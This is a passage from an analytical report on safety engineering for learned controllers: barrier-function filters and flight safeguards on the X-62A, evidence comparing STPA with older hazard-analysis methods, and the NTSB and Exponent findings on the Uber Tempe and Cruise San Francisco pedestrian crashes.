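Suppose the designers choose α(*h*) = 0.2*h*. Working out d*h*/d*t* for a drone that slows down at *u* turns the barrier condition into a simple rule:

*u* ≥ 5 − *h*/*v*.

At 500 m from the fence, *h* is 250, so the drone need not brake but may not speed up. If it is still flying at 50 m/s at 375 m, *h* is 125 and it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the network commands braking of 3 m/s² there, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but if the network commands no braking, the filter substitutes 2.5 m/s². At 250 m, *h* is zero and the drone must brake at the full 5 m/s².

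The rule contains no term for the network, which could be badly trained, malicious or switched off. The rule does contain the distance, the speed and the available braking, and it works only if the filter's values for them are right. Suppose a simpler filter allows the drone to fly at full speed until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. Small errors have large effects:

| Error | True distance when braking starts | Speed at the fence |
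|---|---|---|
| None | 250 m | 0 |
| Distance reading 30 m too long | 220 m | 17 m/s |
| Speed reading 49 m/s instead of 50 | 240 m | 10 m/s |
| Brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 250 m | 22 m/s |

In the second row, the filter starts braking when its reading is 250 m, but the fence is only 220 m away. The drone reaches the fence at √(50² − 2 × 5 × 220) = √300, or about 17 m/s (62 km/h). The gradual filter also lets the drone cross the fence, at about 12 m/s, if the network never brakes by itself.

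The designers can correct for this by adding a margin. If the distance reading is never more than 30 m too long, a filter that acts at 280 m will stop the drone in time. To choose the margin, they need to know the largest possible error, which depends on the instruments.

### What STPA found in Have Leash

Hobbs and colleagues started with five kinds of loss, including death or injury, damage to the aircraft and a failed mission. They derived six hazards from these, including flying too close to another aircraft or to terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace and failing to carry out the planned operations. They then examined the signals between the two aircraft, the ground station and the parts of the wingman.

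The network's commands produced only five requirements. One is that developers train the network with penalties for breaking the limits, or with the filter already running. The others deal with faults, timing and record-keeping. The filter's commands produced 16 requirements, and there are at least 42 for the lead aircraft's signals to the wingman. The counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because Hobbs and colleagues admit that many of the 42 repeat the same checks for one variable after another. But they show how much the analysis focused on the information around the network.

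Any software engineer would recognise many of the scenarios for the filter. It may send a speed in feet per second to a device that expects knots, or take too long over its calculation. An engineer may switch it off and then on again when the aircraft is already outside the fence, where it may have no safe command available. The crew may have to enter new fence coordinates during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues realised that somebody had to check that the wingman was far enough from a new fence to stop in time. After some debate, they put that check in the crew's interface, before the coordinates reach the filter. These findings are useful, and engineers can fix the problems by conventional means.

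Wrong information about the state is harder to deal with. Hobbs and colleagues want the filter to be completely independent of the network, but in their diagram both get their information about the two aircraft from the same source, so only the filter's calculations are independent. If a sensor puts the lead in the wrong place, the network may steer towards a collision and the filter may not prevent it.

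They propose two remedies. The filter must check whether its inputs are plausible, given their history and what the aircraft can do, and alert the pilot if they are not. The safety pilot must also compare the instruments with the view from the cockpit, and flights may take place only in daylight and good visibility. A plausibility check would probably catch a lead aircraft that appears to jump a kilometre in a tenth of a second. It would probably miss a slow drift in the reported position, which the safety pilot would have to notice by looking out of the window.

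The filter also enforces only the limits that someone has written as a function. The wingman should stay out of the lead's jet wash and remain where the safety pilot can see the lead, but the filter does not enforce either rule. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft constraints, because breaking them briefly may be harmless, and leave them to the pilot.

Even a perfect filter can't make the network do its job. If the network kept steering the wingman at the fence, the wingman would stay inside but never join the formation. Hobbs and colleagues count that as a hazard too, so they still need evidence about the network's performance, though more for completing the mission than for preventing a collision.

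Have Leash was a plan, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as work in progress. They also leave open how often the filter may fail to correct an unsafe command and how often it may correct a safe one. As with the pedestrian detector, someone has to decide how many errors of each kind are tolerable.

### Safeguards in flight

Hobbs and colleagues considered two test aircraft for Have Leash, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let AI agents fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controls, steady the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot.

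This system was already proven in the late 1990s, and the school used it unchanged for the AI. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every AI test so far had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16, although he regarded the agents as completely unproven. This is the best evidence for containment, because a safeguard from before modern machine learning worked on learned agents. Gray says that after a safety trip things still seem to get worse for a moment before slowly improving. Containment therefore depends on spare room, which an aircraft high above the ground has and a car 16 m from a pedestrian does not.

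A safety trip ends the test, whereas a filter of the kind Hobbs and colleagues planned would let it continue. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that a related filter, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter enforced limits on altitude, g and position relative to a virtual fence. They know of no earlier use of such a filter on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

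Guardrails uses a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The computer keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now, and takes *h* to be the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path, provided that the turn also ends safely. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*).

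The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. λ is close to zero far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup takes over. For the g limit, the filter clipped the command instead.

Pilots tried to break the limits in 14 test points over five flights. In one test, a pilot pushed the aircraft first towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then towards a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept it between them. Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, but in some tests the measured g exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. They modelled the controls as responding to a command with a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. They say that the safety assurances depend on the choice of model. Their model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

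Two other problems came from the filter's design. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, which the original limits did not prohibit. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow.

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI controllers as well as people, but on these flights it supervised only human pilots. The mathematics is the same for both, so the result should carry over wherever the model is accurate. Where it is inaccurate, a network might send command sequences that a human pilot following a test plan would never try, and the g limit had little margin for them.

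In April 2026, a programme on the X-62 VISTA tested an outside developer's agent and improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, according to the Test Pilot School's account in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The school gives no figures for how well the rules worked. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. As agents move from a one-of-a-kind test aircraft to more ordinary ones, it becomes more important to know which of the safeguards can be used on the new aircraft.

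### Where the state comes from

A safeguard is limited by its information about the state, and that information can be wrong in aviation too. Bowers and Thomas illustrate this with an uncrewed aircraft that must abort its landing in a strong crosswind. It has no crosswind sensor because the designers considered one redundant, so the software infers the wind at the landing site from how much the aircraft slips sideways higher up. The inference is wrong, and the aircraft aborts its landing while short of fuel. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so he expects a landing and doesn't force one in time.

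The rule that kept the A320's thrust reversers shut at Warsaw was also a safeguard, and it contributed to the accident because compression of the shock absorbers was a poor measure of whether the aircraft had landed.

Still, engineers can list these errors and bound most of them. Instruments on the aircraft measure its height, speed and g, and a virtual fence is a set of numbers that the crew enters. In Have Leash, even the other aircraft transmits its own position. A pedestrian transmits nothing, so a monitor on a car has to detect her with sensors and software that interprets their data.

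That changes the kind of error the monitor has to tolerate. Designers can allow for a 30 m error in the distance to the fence by adding 30 m to the safety margin, but a larger margin does not help if the perception system doesn't report the pedestrian at all, because the filter cannot calculate *h* for her.

A defender of containment can reply that the monitor only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not recognise pedestrians. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can often do that without any learning. This makes the monitor's task easier and its errors easier to study, and such a monitor would probably have detected the woman in the dark coat. But it would also stop the car for steam or a drifting plastic bag, even with a van close behind, unless software sorted harmless returns from dangerous ones. The more sorting the software does, the more the monitor resembles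 the detector it is there to check.

Aircraft may soon face a version of this problem. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent on the X-62A made 27 intercepts over eight flights. The agent located its target, a crewed T-38 jet, with an infrared sensor on the aircraft, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. The announcement gives no error rates for the sensor. The safety trips can still protect the aircraft's height and speed even if the sensor is wrong. A jet against the sky is much easier to find than a person in a street at dusk, but a filter that had to keep the X-62A away from the T-38 using only the infrared track would still fail if the track was wrong.

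The claim that engineers need no new kind of evidence about the component therefore holds reasonably well for limits on altitude, g and airspace. They have to find out how large the instruments' errors can be, how accurate the model is and whether the pilot can take over in time, all of which flight testers have long known how to study. For a car among pedestrians, however, they have to show that the monitor detects nearly everyone in its path at least 16.2 m away, which is almost the same requirement the analysts wrote for the detector.

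## What studies comparing STPA with other methods found

The engineers who analysed the Valkyrie and Have Leash found flaws by using STPA, but they did not ask a second team to look for the same flaws with fault trees or FMEA. Other researchers have made such comparisons, mostly on systems without learned components. Some counted the hazards or requirements that each method produced. A few ran a harder and more informative test of whether analysts could find a flaw that had caused a real incident.

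### Counting what each method produces

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in late 2014. Most were master's students who knew something about embedded software but little about safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The table gives the average results.

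| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements written | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA scored highest on both measures, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. It also took the longest, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it less efficient on that basis alone. But dividing each method's share of the requirements by its time shows that students using STPA wrote about 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA, and 45% more than those using fault trees. The STPA students also used nearly all of their 120 minutes, so they might have found more with a longer session.

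The study's main weakness is how it measured the results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of real cases found, but they use it for the share of everything the students wrote down, whether or not it mattered. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so a requirement that two groups both wrote apparently counted twice. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which probably favours her method. The study was also small, with 21 students producing nine group reports, three for each method.

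The experimenters were not neutral either. MIT lists a 2016 paper in which Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Thomas try out their own STPA-based approach on a BMW cruise control. Still, the experiment shows that beginners can use STPA after two hours of training, and the participants found it about as easy to understand as the older methods.

A comparison from aviation has a similar problem with its benchmark. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarises 60 earlier uses of STPA. In one of them, Kip Johnson (2017) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, a standard method in which analysts list an aircraft's functions and work out what happens if each one fails. Separate expert teams analysed an uncrewed aircraft that could detect and avoid other traffic.

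Johnson looked at nine categories of unsafe coordination between controllers. Functional hazard analysis found no scenarios in five of them, which contain about 45% of the known scenarios, and missed 55% of those in the other four, so it found only about a quarter of the total. But the known scenarios seem to be the ones that STPA had identified, in which case STPA could hardly have scored less than 100%. The summary gives no figure for hazards that only the functional hazard analysis team found.

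### Flaws that caused real incidents

A real incident is a better basis for comparing methods, because the analysts don't decide what counts as a flaw. Faisal Jamal, Thomas and colleagues used one in *Comparative Analysis of Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2022). In HAZOP, which is common in the chemical industry, a team uses guide words such as "more" and "less" to consider how a process could depart from its design. According to MIT's summary, one expert team analysed a real system with HAZOP and another used STPA, and neither knew that flaws in the system had led to a hazardous and costly incident.

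The STPA team found dangerous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident. But only one team used each method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the team. The choice of system also favoured STPA, which is well suited to incidents involving people and automation. The HAZOP team might have done better with a corroded pipe.

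Thomas had used the same study design in 2020 on a cooling system and its automation. As Thomas and Van Houdt describe it, professional teams worked separately with fault trees, FMEA and STPA, without knowing about the incidents that had occurred in operation. Only the STPA team identified the critical flaws, which included unsafe behaviour by the automation in certain conditions and undocumented assumptions about what the operators would do.

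The most impressive case is an engine control system that Rolls-Royce examined with STPA in 2014, after it had already been through the standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight testing. The analysts found a potentially catastrophic failure scenario that everyone had overlooked, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed systems with the same purpose for other aircraft without using STPA, and on two occasions such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt say that the STPA analysts had identified the same causes years earlier on the equivalent system, and that the remedies adopted after the second event matched the analysts' remedies.

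The analysis came before the events, so hindsight cannot explain the result. It would be even more convincing if someone other than Thomas had judged how closely the predictions matched the events. The case also shows that STPA is good at finding incomplete requirements, which caused the control system to give an unsafe command, as in the accidents to the Mars lander and the A320. An analyst can find such a flaw by asking in which situations the command would be dangerous.

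### What experts thought of it

Thomas and Van Houdt mainly describe a trial with about 20 experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts (EASA and ANAC), the UN's civil aviation organisation (ICAO) and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The experts learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They compared their findings with the earlier assessments and with problems that had emerged in operation.

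More than two-thirds of respondents agreed on each question in the final survey. All respondents said STPA gave them a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about human behaviour and automation. Most believed it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

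The participants were experienced, and several worked for agencies that had approved systems with the standard methods, so they had no obvious reason to favor STPA. But the survey measures only their opinions. They had just taken a course in one method, and they answered the 737 MAX question knowing what had gone wrong. Some had also missed part of the 737 MAX discussion. Thomas and Van Houdt report that participants discovered real flaws that earlier teams had overlooked, which is stronger evidence, but they don't say how many flaws or in how many systems. They also acknowledge that the trial did not cover a full certification project.

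Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached similar conclusions in a 2021 trial that Thomas also led. According to MIT's summary, they used STPA to find flaws in control equipment that teams using traditional methods had missed. They considered STPA a suitable complement to their existing reviews, a smaller role than Leveson has in mind.

The aviation experts also thought that STPA would help with increasing autonomy. Thomas and Van Houdt say that STAMP covers systems with artificial intelligence, but only one of their 60 summaries mentions AI, in connection with cockpit automation in test aircraft. The endorsement is therefore based on experience with other kinds of automation.

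*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) examines a system closer to the invented car, an automatic emergency brake that uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver and brakes if necessary. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is another systems approach, in which analysts study how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause an accident. The researchers judged how applicable the four methods are to automated vehicles using a model from research on why people accept new technology. This can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it doesn't test whether any of the methods would predict the objects that the sensors overlook. The researchers also discuss combining the four methods.

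### Automated vehicles and drones

Most applications of STPA to automated vehicles involve no second method. In 2016, Thomas and Megan France analysed four designs for an automated parking system in *Engineering for Humans*, a report to General Motors. According to MIT's summary, more automation made some of the driver's unsafe control actions less serious but introduced new ones. The highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions for engineers to prevent. This doesn't mean that these designs are 50% more dangerous, since some of the additional actions may be rare or easy to prevent. The summary covers commands from the driver and the automation, but mentions no learned component and no comparison with real errors in detecting obstacles.

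Yang, Di and colleagues, from the Chinese car maker FAW and the consultancy Omnex, analysed a motorway pilot in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. The system is at level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which means the car drives and watches the road itself but a person must be ready to take over. The preliminary results include 13 hazards and 24 control flows, and cover the controllers that choose the destination and follow the planned path. They leave out the controller that chooses manoeuvres, which the researchers consider the most critical.

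The researchers' diagram shows perception as a set of sensors feeding a system that combines their data. They stop before identifying causal scenarios, so they do not examine why perception might miss something. One of their unsafe control actions is that the car gives no steering or speed command "while avoiding objects on the highway". This description includes no distance or speed, so an engineer could not derive anything like the 16.2 m requirement from it.

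Yang and colleagues also argue that STPA could in theory produce a complete set of driving scenarios, because analysts derive the scenarios from interactions between the car and its environment instead of listing them beforehand. But the analysts still have to think of everything that belongs in the model of the environment, just as they have to think of the contexts in which control actions are unsafe.

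Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) did carry out the causal step in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*. Their team at KTH in Stockholm was preparing an experimental car and a truck for a competition in which vehicles coordinate by radio. They identified 98 unsafe control actions. One scenario affects the whole vehicle: the radio link and the perception system fail at the same time, and the vehicle loses track of those around it. Their work led to changes in the vehicle's design. However, they treated perception as either working or failing, and did not test when it would fail.

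In 2025, Leveson and Thomas helped to analyse a vision-based landing system that relies on printed tags, which software normally locates and decodes by fixed rules. MIT's summary describes a control structure, unsafe control actions and ways to prevent them. The team expects these measures to make landings safer, but the summary reports no comparison with cases in which the camera missed a tag.

Celik and colleagues (2022) analysed a learned component, the perception part of a system that prevents collisions with pedestrians. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) describes the purpose of that work as eliciting safety requirements. The analysts of the invented car also elicited safety requirements. DeepSTPA examined the learned component in more depth, but its designers rated its advantages themselves.

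A direct test would not be hard to design. One team would use STPA to list the conditions in which a detector is likely to miss people, and another would use a specialised method such as CV-HAZOP. The developers would then photograph pedestrians in all the listed conditions, and in some that neither team had listed, and count how many the detector missed. None of the teams that compared STPA with an older method ran such a test. Their evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is about commands, procedures and the logic of conventional software.

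### Time, access and skill

Estimates of how much effort STPA takes vary widely. The Stuttgart students needed about a quarter more time for it than for FMEA. Sulaman (2014) analysed a collision avoidance system in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* and concluded that the method takes moderate effort. The defence company L3Harris told an STPA workshop in 2020 that it identified relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a method can take longer in total and still find more hazards per hour. But measuring hazards per hour favours long lists, and a company's talk at a workshop for users of the method is weak evidence.

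For cars, the larger obstacle may be access to information. A car maker typically buys the detector from a supplier, and neither company wants to show the other everything. Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 safety specialists in the Swedish car industry, with an average of 15 years' experience. Twelve said car makers and suppliers don't share all technical information with each other. Twelve also said a supplier does not receive the definition of the vehicle function its part belongs to, and eight said suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. Without this information, a supplier can't draw the control structure or derive the hazards.

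Nouri and colleagues estimate that analysing the whole system would take the supplier of a vision system about four times the effort of analysing its own part. They based the estimate on the number of elements in two diagrams, eight and two, rather than on measured time. They propose a version of STPA in which the supplier starts from the car maker's safety requirements and models only its own part. After seeing an example, 11 of the 14 specialists preferred this version for such a supplier.

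The proposal makes sense commercially, but it defeats part of STPA's purpose. A supplier that receives the 16.2 m requirement can look for reasons its detector might not meet it, but cannot notice that the distance should have been 19.0 m because the controller waits for three reports before braking. Only the car maker could find that mistake, and it would need to know how the detector's reports change from one image to the next.

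Results also depend on who does the analysis. Oscarsson and colleagues found the search for causes the most difficult, slow and repetitive step. They describe it as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of more causes, so its completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination. Thomas and Van Houdt want an expert facilitator on every project, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and warn that success is limited without one. This makes a poor result harder to interpret, because a defender of the method can always blame the facilitator.

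There is some evidence that STPA gives consistent results. Thomas and Van Houdt report that when other groups later used the Rolls-Royce control system to compare analysts with standard STPA training, the analysts consistently found the flaws, including the catastrophic one. Older methods are not necessarily more repeatable. According to *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), HAZOP teams can reach different results on nominally identical plants, partly because they judge likelihoods and consequences differently.

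STPA analysts avoid arguments about likelihood because they don't estimate it, but they can still disagree about which contexts to consider.

### Long lists without priorities

STPA leaves out likelihood, which caused a practical problem when Oscarsson and colleagues tried to rank their findings. They turned the unsafe control actions into constraints and rated them on the scale of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. The ratings combine severity, exposure and controllability, as in HARA.

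Almost every constraint received the highest rating because the experimental car had no airbags, the vehicles used nearly all the controllers in every manoeuvre of the competition, and the designers did not expect the driver to intervene. These are good reasons for caution, but the team could not use the ratings to decide what to work on first. It instead recommended focusing on problems that kept appearing in the causal scenarios, such as the vehicle's inability to detect a loss of traction. That is a sensible way to start, though a problem can appear in many scenarios that rarely occur.

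In a 2021 MIT thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo propose another solution. They keep the risk matrix, a grid that usually plots severity against likelihood, but replace subjective guesses about likelihood with a structured assessment of how effective the safeguards are. They demonstrate the matrix on a planned rotary-wing aircraft.

This suits a hazard that engineers can block with an interlock, since they can examine the interlock. The designers of the invented car would find it harder to use. If they added a radar as a safeguard, they could judge it only by measuring how often it missed people the camera also missed.

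## What crashes of automated vehicles show

The studies that compared STPA with older methods did not count a real detector's errors in perceiving pedestrians. Crash investigations provide more direct evidence of such errors, because an automated car records its sensor readings and its software's interpretation of them many times a second. Investigators have reconstructed two pedestrian crashes in unusual detail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Each crash raises the questions of whether better perception would have prevented the harm if the rest of the car had stayed the same, and whether a constraint on the car's behaviour would have prevented it if perception had been no better.

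### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of warning

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system was travelling at about 71 km/h with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman in a dark coat was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was 107 m away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

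| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
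| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The predictions went wrong because of two rules. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been and treated it as new. It then used the label to predict the object's path, with a vehicle or bicycle travelling along its lane and an unknown object staying put. As a result, the process model alternated between showing a stationary object and one moving parallel to the car, and it did not show a woman walking into the car's path until the last 1.2 seconds.

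The pedestrian's positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. She was 3 m from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the lane next to the car's, about 6 m from the median, judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.8 m/s, and a straight line through the two positions puts her in the car's lane when the car arrived. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and needed about 42 m to stop, even within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking.

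At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 70 km/h, so it had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Tempe's police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². When a situation required harder braking than the cap allowed, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the cap after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

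The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Removing the pause before braking would have achieved little on its own, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A car that began to brake at once would still have reached the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from the first instant, it would have reached her at about 28 km/h. An analyst who examined the pause, the 7 m/s² cap and the limit on build-up one at a time could have found each of them reasonable.

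### Two explanations for one death

One argument for blaming perception is that the system might have predicted the woman's crossing from her measured speed if it had steadily labelled her as a pedestrian. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. But Uber had also changed the software's rules so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of better labels from that of better rules.

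The NTSB is unclear about why the labels were wrong. In one passage it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalking. In another it says the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not expect them to cross outside a crosswalk, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. If the first explanation is right, the designers left a common situation out of the requirements, as the A320's designers did. If the second is right, the classifier made the kind of error that some engineers want a separate discipline for.

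A different rule would have saved the pedestrian even if the software had given her the same labels. If it had kept her past positions, it could have calculated her path without settling what she was. Deleting them was the same flaw as the invented controller's rule for discarding a pedestrian's track, and any engineer could have found it by reading the design. Whether to call it unsafe control depends on where one draws the boundary between perception and control. Many engineers would count tracking as part of perception. By that definition this was a perception error, but it came from a written rule, and more training images would not have fixed it.

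Uber did not need a new method to foresee that a pedestrian might jaywalk. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet the software had no provision for jaywalkers.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, a separate safeguard that Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors that detected her at 50 m, but in the recording from the automated system's forward camera she first becomes visible about two seconds before impact, less than 40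 m away. According to the NTSB, the streetlights made the road easier to see than the video suggests. A closed-course test by the British laboratory Thatcham Research, using the same model and speed, also ended with no collision or a much slower one.

The Volvo system had to recognise a pedestrian with its own radar and camera, so its success would also have depended on perception, though from a second source.

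### The operator as the last safeguard

The one-second pause could help only if the operator was watching the road, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. In a later night-time test on the same road, a police officer could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 m.

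The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Her inattention mattered, but the design gave her a task that people are known to do badly. The NTSB describes research showing that people who supervise an automated system become less likely to notice its failures as those failures become rarer. It had already found inattention and over-reliance on automation in the 2016 Tesla crash that Dobbe discusses. The software also gave her no signal when action suppression began, though the design depended on her to act at that moment.

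Uber had removed other checks on her. Until autumn 2017 each car carried a second employee, who noted unusual events while the first watched the road. After a tablet made note-taking simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rules on phones. Uber had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. In STAMP's terms, the supervisors were controllers whose process model showed operators as attentive, and they seldom used the feedback that could have corrected it.

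The NTSB lists Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Its account therefore contains nearly everything a STAMP analyst would want, but it ranks the operator first, and Leveson's model gives no reason to rank any single controller first.

### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove another 6 m with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

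A filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator contains two investigations that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, which is partly redacted. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

At first, the robotaxi correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they might hit each other, which could put one of them in front of the car. So after the Nissan struck the woman in the next lane, the robotaxi continued at about 28 km/h and sped up slightly.

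Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. It calculates that the last moment for a successful brake command was 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, at a distance of 6.55 m. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that moment, when the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point of impact. As Exponent says, most human drivers would probably have failed, because they need two to three seconds to react to something unexpected at night, but a computer needs less time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also holds that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid the initial impact.

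Only an earlier response to the events in the next lane could have reliably prevented the impact. The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane at almost exactly the 0.78-second mark, so even detecting her the instant she landed would have left no margin. Faster recognition could have made the impact less severe, since the car did not start braking until 0.25 seconds before it.

The dragging had a different cause. After registering a collision, the robotaxi's software chose its response based partly on the location of the impact, which it took from the last available track. Just before the impact, the robotaxi's own bodywork or the woman's position on the ground had hidden nearly all of her from the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and pulled over to the outermost lane, instead of making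 an emergency stop and staying there as it would have done after a frontal collision.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software looked for a place to stop further on. The car accelerated to 12 km/h. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped when a check for vehicle faults found that one rear wheel had been turning differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction.

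### What the dragging required

The robotaxi would presumably have stayed where it was, and not dragged her, if the lidar track had put her in front of the car or if the software had recognised her legs in the camera image. After the impact, the collision software needed her position. Better classification would not have helped, because the software already treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person, as Exponent notes.

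A constraint on control could also have made the pedestrian's position unimportant. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that, after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it could move. The robotaxi had registered an impact, and its software assumed that anything it hit might be a person. A rule against moving after such an impact until somebody had checked would have kept it in place, whatever the lidar and the map showed. Exponent similarly says that human drivers would not have driven on without finding out what they had hit.

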